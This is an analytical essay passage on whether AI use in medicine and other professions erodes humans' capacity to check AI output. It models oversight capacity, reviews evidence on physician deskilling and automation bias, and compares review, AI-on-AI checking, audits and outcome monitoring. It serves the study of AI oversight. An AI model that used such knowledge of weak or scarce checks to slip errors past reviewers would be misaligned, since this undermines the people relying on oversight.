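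Having a resident practice this way would be fairly cheap. If she earns $65,100 a year for 2,880 hours of work, a 20-minute visit costs about $7.50 in pay. Ten minutes of a supervising physician's time adds $21.70. A thousand visits without AI would therefore cost about $29,000, about a sixth of one year's federal support for a resident. But the clinic would have to pass up the 32-cent alternative each time, so it would probably need a rule or a payment to do so.

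Simulation has the strongest trial evidence. In *The NCSBN National Simulation Study* (2014), Hayden and colleagues randomly assigned students at ten American nursing schools to spend up to 10, 25 or 50 percent of their clinical hours on simulated patients. The three groups did about equally well on the licensing exam and on tests of knowledge and clinical skill. But every group spent at least half its clinical hours with real patients, and the schools used trained staff and carefully designed scenarios, which cost money. The trial is good evidence that simulation can replace some practice, but weak evidence about a profession in which AI has taken most of it.

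## How fast could the capacity to check AI shrink?

A profession that trains fewer experts will also have fewer people who can tell when an AI system is wrong. *Oversight capacity* is the amount of AI work that competent people can check, and the share of errors they would catch. For one profession in one year, it is roughly:

Oversight capacity = experts × hours each spends checking × checks per hour × share of errors caught

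Suppose 1,000 family physicians each spend 500 hours a year checking AI visits, at 12 checks an hour, and catch 80 percent of the errors. Together they do 6 million checks a year, which find as many errors as 4.8 million perfect checks would. Capacity is the product of these four factors, so if each fell by 10 percent, capacity would fall by 34 percent (0.9⁴ = 0.66).

Clinics control two of the factors directly. If AI took over enough paperwork, physicians could spend 1,000 hours a year on checking instead of 500, which would double capacity with the same number of physicians. Clinics could also ask for 20 checks an hour instead of 12, though physicians in a hurry would presumably miss more errors. The number of experts and the share of errors they catch are harder to control, and either could fall unintentionally.

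### Fewer experts

A simple model is enough to show how quickly the number of experts could fall:

Next year's experts = (1 − exit rate) × this year's experts + arrivals

The United States has roughly a million active physicians. Suppose 3 percent leave each year, which implies a career of about 33 years, and 30,000 new physicians replace them. If arrivals halve to 15,000, the total falls to 985,000 after one year and 970,450 after two. It is about 13 percent lower after ten years and 23 percent lower after twenty. The decline slows because 3 percent of a smaller profession is fewer people, and the total would eventually settle at 500,000.

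Medicine would react more slowly than this at first. Medical school and the shortest residency take seven years, so if schools halved their intake tomorrow, 30,000 new physicians would still enter practice each year until the students already in training had all qualified. Physicians could retire early without any such delay. They put off retirement when their incomes rise, so some would probably leave sooner if AI lowered their pay. The last row of the table assumes that the exit rate rises to 5 percent at once.

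| | Experts after 10 years | Experts after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Arrivals halve now | −13% | −23% |
| Arrivals halve in seven years | −4% | −16% |
| Arrivals halve in seven years, and 5 percent leave each year from now on | −20% | −40% |

The first row is closer to law or software, where an employer can stop hiring beginners this year. In medicine, a government that watched admissions would see the decline years ahead but would need seven years to reverse it.

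### Losing a skill

*Deskilling* is the loss of an ability through disuse. The best-known evidence for it in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then did colonoscopies with or without AI, depending on the date of the examination. The study, which Zhou (2025) reviews in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction of AI with 648 from the three months after. The 19 physicians, who had 28 years of experience on average, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of the unaided examinations before and 22.4 percent after.

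Critics offered other explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the physicians may have been tired or rushed, because the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, nearly doubled from 795 to 1,382. He also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the physicians may only have changed their habits. Zhou pointed out that the study did not report how long the physicians spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

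The patients also differed before and after, but the later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so detection should have risen rather than fallen. However, physicians using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Using AI support makes endoscopists lose skills, study finds*. That is below their rate of 28.4 percent before AI arrived, which suggests that something besides disuse lowered detection both with and without AI. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

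Two other studies found no decline. In one, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. Across 4,712 matched examinations, detection did not fall in the rooms without AI, and physicians who had already been good at finding adenomas improved.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian trial in which 13 physicians worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the physicians found a growth of at least 5 millimetres over 5,013 colonoscopies. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

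| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced physicians | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced physicians | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced physicians while it was on. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may have been temporary, because the Polish physicians were still using AI in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. But the Japanese physicians were also still using AI, and they did not get worse.

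The Norwegian trial is weaker evidence of no harm than it looks. Three of the seven less experienced physicians did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The group was also about a year and a half further into the study by then, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden some loss. For the experienced physicians, the margin of error allows a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. A drop of that size is possible, but one unrandomised comparison found it and two studies found no drop, which is weak evidence that it would happen everywhere.

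### Never gaining it

A beginner who relies on AI may never learn to do the task without it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a review of randomised trials, found that trainees detect more adenomas while the software is on. None of the trials tested them afterwards without it.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 developers two coding tasks that required a software library none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The developers who had the assistant scored about 4 points lower, and they had not finished the tasks significantly faster.

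The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs to check what AI writes. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them alone.

Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how developers used the assistant. Four developers who had it write everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 percent. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65 percent. The groups were tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so the higher scores may partly reflect greater curiosity. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so we can't tell from it whether the others would have caught up within a month.

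Cheap AI may further reduce people's capacity to check it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was removed.

Tests without AI may be a partial remedy. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming practice site from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement, except among users on the rosters of two competitions that ban AI. The paper attributes the exception to selection, because qualifying for those competitions favors people who use AI alongside practice rather than in place of it. If so, an exam without AI can identify who has learned the skill, but it may not make anyone learn it.

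Skill can therefore change much faster than headcount. If the Polish result was a real loss, unaided detection fell by about a fifth in three months. In the headcount model, halving arrivals takes 18 years to reduce the number of experts by as much. But skill may also recover faster. A physician who is out of practice can practise again, and may not need to if the Norwegian result holds, whereas training a new physician takes at least seven years.

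### Missing errors while looking at them

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when one's own judgement would have caught the error. It requires no loss of skill, so it can appear on the first day a physician works with AI.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but some of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20 percent of the time and the most experienced about 45 percent. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment didn't measure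 how accurate the radiologists were without one.

A later study in *Radiology* tracked readers' eyes. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI had missed the cancer. They also spent less time looking at the relevant area. Mammograms with four or more AI marks took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for those with none, which lowers the number of checks per hour.

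Experience may protect against some errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's blood vessels, and the AI sometimes flagged a harmless feature. Inexperienced readers rated 63 percent of these scans as normal without AI and 23 percent with it. Very experienced readers rated 63 percent as normal with and without AI. Experts may find it easier to dismiss a false alarm than to find a cancer the AI missed, because the false alarm shows them where to look.

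The usual remedies don't work reliably. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to AI more when its answers are harder to check, and explanations from the AI sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Physicians with training in AI literacy were still misled by a model's mistakes in a trial that Sánchez (2026) describes in *Augmentation or erosion?*

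These were mostly laboratory tests, in which people meet far more errors than they would at work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. Researchers compared the notes of physicians who had its help with those of physicians who didn't, and found no sign that physicians were copying its assessments. This is reassuring about routine use, but it doesn't show what they would have done with a wrong assessment.

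### When the reviewer makes things worse

So far, a check has always been worth something, however poor. But a reviewer can also overrule an answer that was right. Review improves the results only if:

error rate × share of errors caught > (1 − error rate) × share of right answers spoiled

The table assumes that physicians catch 39 percent of the AI's errors, as in the eye-tracking study, and that each review costs $10.85, as in the blood-pressure example.

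| The AI is right | Errors caught per 1,000 reviews | Review does harm if the physician spoils more than | Cost of review per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% of the time | 31 | 3.4% of right answers | $350 |
| 99% of the time | 3.9 | 0.4% | $2,800 |
| 99.9% of the time | 0.4 | 0.04% | $28,000 |

As the AI improves, the reviewer has to become extremely reluctant to overrule it, and at some point nearly all her corrections are mistakes. The cost of finding each remaining error also rises eightfold from the first row to the second and tenfold from the second to the third.

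The 92 percent in the first row comes from a randomised trial published in 2024, in which fifty physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that those with GPT-4 scored 76 percent and the others 74 percent, a difference that could be chance. The physicians with GPT-4 were also only slightly faster, at 519 seconds per case against 565. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, so physicians gained almost nothing from using a tool that outscored them. The experiments on GPT-5.4 and physicians' plans described earlier found something similar with a much newer model, so the case for letting AI work alone on such tasks is hard to dismiss.

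Software has already screened people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking its readings. In a trial of 900 people described by Sánchez, it found 87.2 percent of cases and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of the people without the disease, enough to meet the targets agreed with the FDA for the trial.

Breast screening partly supports the opposite conclusion. In the Swedish trial, radiologists working with AI found 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, and both groups correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women. The trial shows that AI helps radiologists, but it had no group in which AI read the mammograms alone, so it couldn't measure how much the radiologists added.

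The case against review is strongest where someone has tested the AI alone on the kinds of patients and information it will handle in practice. The GPT-4 trial doesn't meet that condition because its cases were tidy written summaries. Members of the public did far worse than the models alone when they had to describe their own symptoms. A physician who examines the patient, rather than only rereading the AI's answer, can add facts the AI never had.

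### Is checking the scarce resource?

Even if each check is worthwhile, there may be too many to do. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that AI makes producing work so cheap that the economy's limit becomes people's capacity to verify it. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing and knowledge grow. The cost of verifying it is:

Cost to verify = expert's wage × time until errors show ÷ expert's experience

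A programmer learns within seconds whether code runs, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a decision was good, and someone is responsible for the outcome in the meantime. Experience shortens verification because an expert can often foresee the result. But if a verifier with twice the experience takes half the time and earns 2.5 times as much, verification gets 25 percent more expensive.

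A task is safe to hand over only if AI is cheaper than the worker and checking its work costs less than the firm is willing to spend. If AI is cheap but the check is too expensive, firms are tempted to skip the check, which Catalini and colleagues call the "Runaway Risk Zone". Doctronic's prescription renewals were a small example, because even a two-minute check cost more than the patient paid. Firms that don't pay for the resulting harm have even less reason to check.

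The model also links the volume of routine work to training, because expertise grows through schooling and practice together and fades without them. Suppose the two count equally and AI takes over three-quarters of the routine work that beginners practise on. New expertise would then accumulate half as fast as before (0.25^0.5 = 0.5). If simulation replaced the lost hours and were 80 percent as good as real work, expertise would accumulate 92 percent as fast as before. The shortage of verifiers therefore depends heavily on the quality of simulated practice. The nursing trial described earlier replaced at most half of students' clinical hours, which is less than the three-quarters assumed here.

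In the blood-pressure example, five minutes of physician review costs 34 times as much as the AI's 32-cent answer. A million dollars would buy about 3.1 million AI visits, and checking them all would take more than 100 physicians working full-time for a year.

But nobody would buy 3.1 million visits unless patients wanted them. If AI conducted all of today's visits, and physicians spent five minutes checking each one and redid a fifth of them at 20 minutes each, they would average nine minutes a visit instead of 20. The number of visits would have to more than double before checking and redoing them took more physician time than visits do now. The same is true of the office work in OpenAI's GDPval study, where review took about a quarter as long as the task. Over the next few years, a shortage of checking time seems more likely in software, where one person can run many agents at once, than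 in family medicine, where demand grows with the number of patients and how often they seek care.

Catalini and colleagues also describe a process that works against the shortage, although they present it as a problem for experts. Whenever an expert corrects an AI system, she creates training data that helps the next version work without her. They call this the "Codifier's Curse". It threatens her income but also leaves fewer errors for the remaining experts to find. Whether checking becomes scarce depends on whether errors per task fall faster than the number of tasks grows, and we can't determine that from a theoretical model.

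### Other ways to check

The cheapest alternative is to have a second AI system review the first. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 errors in 100,000 visits and a second system catches 90 percent of the errors it is able to recognise. If the two fail independently, 100 errors remain. If the second system shares half of the first's blind spots, it misses those 500 errors and 50 of the other 500, which leaves 550. Catalini and colleagues warn that this arrangement creates false confidence, because the records show that every visit was checked. Experts would still have to measure how often both systems miss the same errors, using cases whose correct answers people have established, and decide what to do when the systems disagree.

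Auditing a random sample saves far more expert time. If an AI is wrong in 1 percent of visits, a physician who checks 300 random ones has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. That takes 25 hours, whether the AI handles 10,000 visits a year or 10 million. The time does depend on the auditor's skill, and one who notices only half of the errors needs to check 600 visits for the same assurance. An audit also does nothing for patients outside the sample, must be repeated after each major update, and is poor at finding rare disasters. Checking enough visits to find an error that occurs once in 100,000 would take more than ten physicians working for a year.

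Outcome monitoring means waiting to see what happens to patients. It can reveal errors that no reviewer would have noticed and doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of the AI's answer. The Swedish trial followed more than 100,000 women and counted the cancers that appeared between screenings, but its results didn't show whether AI had lowered the rate of these cancers or only kept it from rising. AI's effect on deaths is also unknown. Pathologists also had to confirm each cancer.

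Someone also has to look at the outcomes. Sánchez cites a system that hospitals were already using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an independent test, it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, and routine use had not exposed this poor performance. Reports from physicians can help, but according to *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, a reporting system must not add much to their workload. That is hard to arrange when the same people do both the reporting and the checking.

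None of these methods measures whether the experts are getting worse. The Polish centres could see a drop in unaided detection only because they kept doing some colonoscopies without AI. A hospital that uses the software for every patient can't make that comparison.
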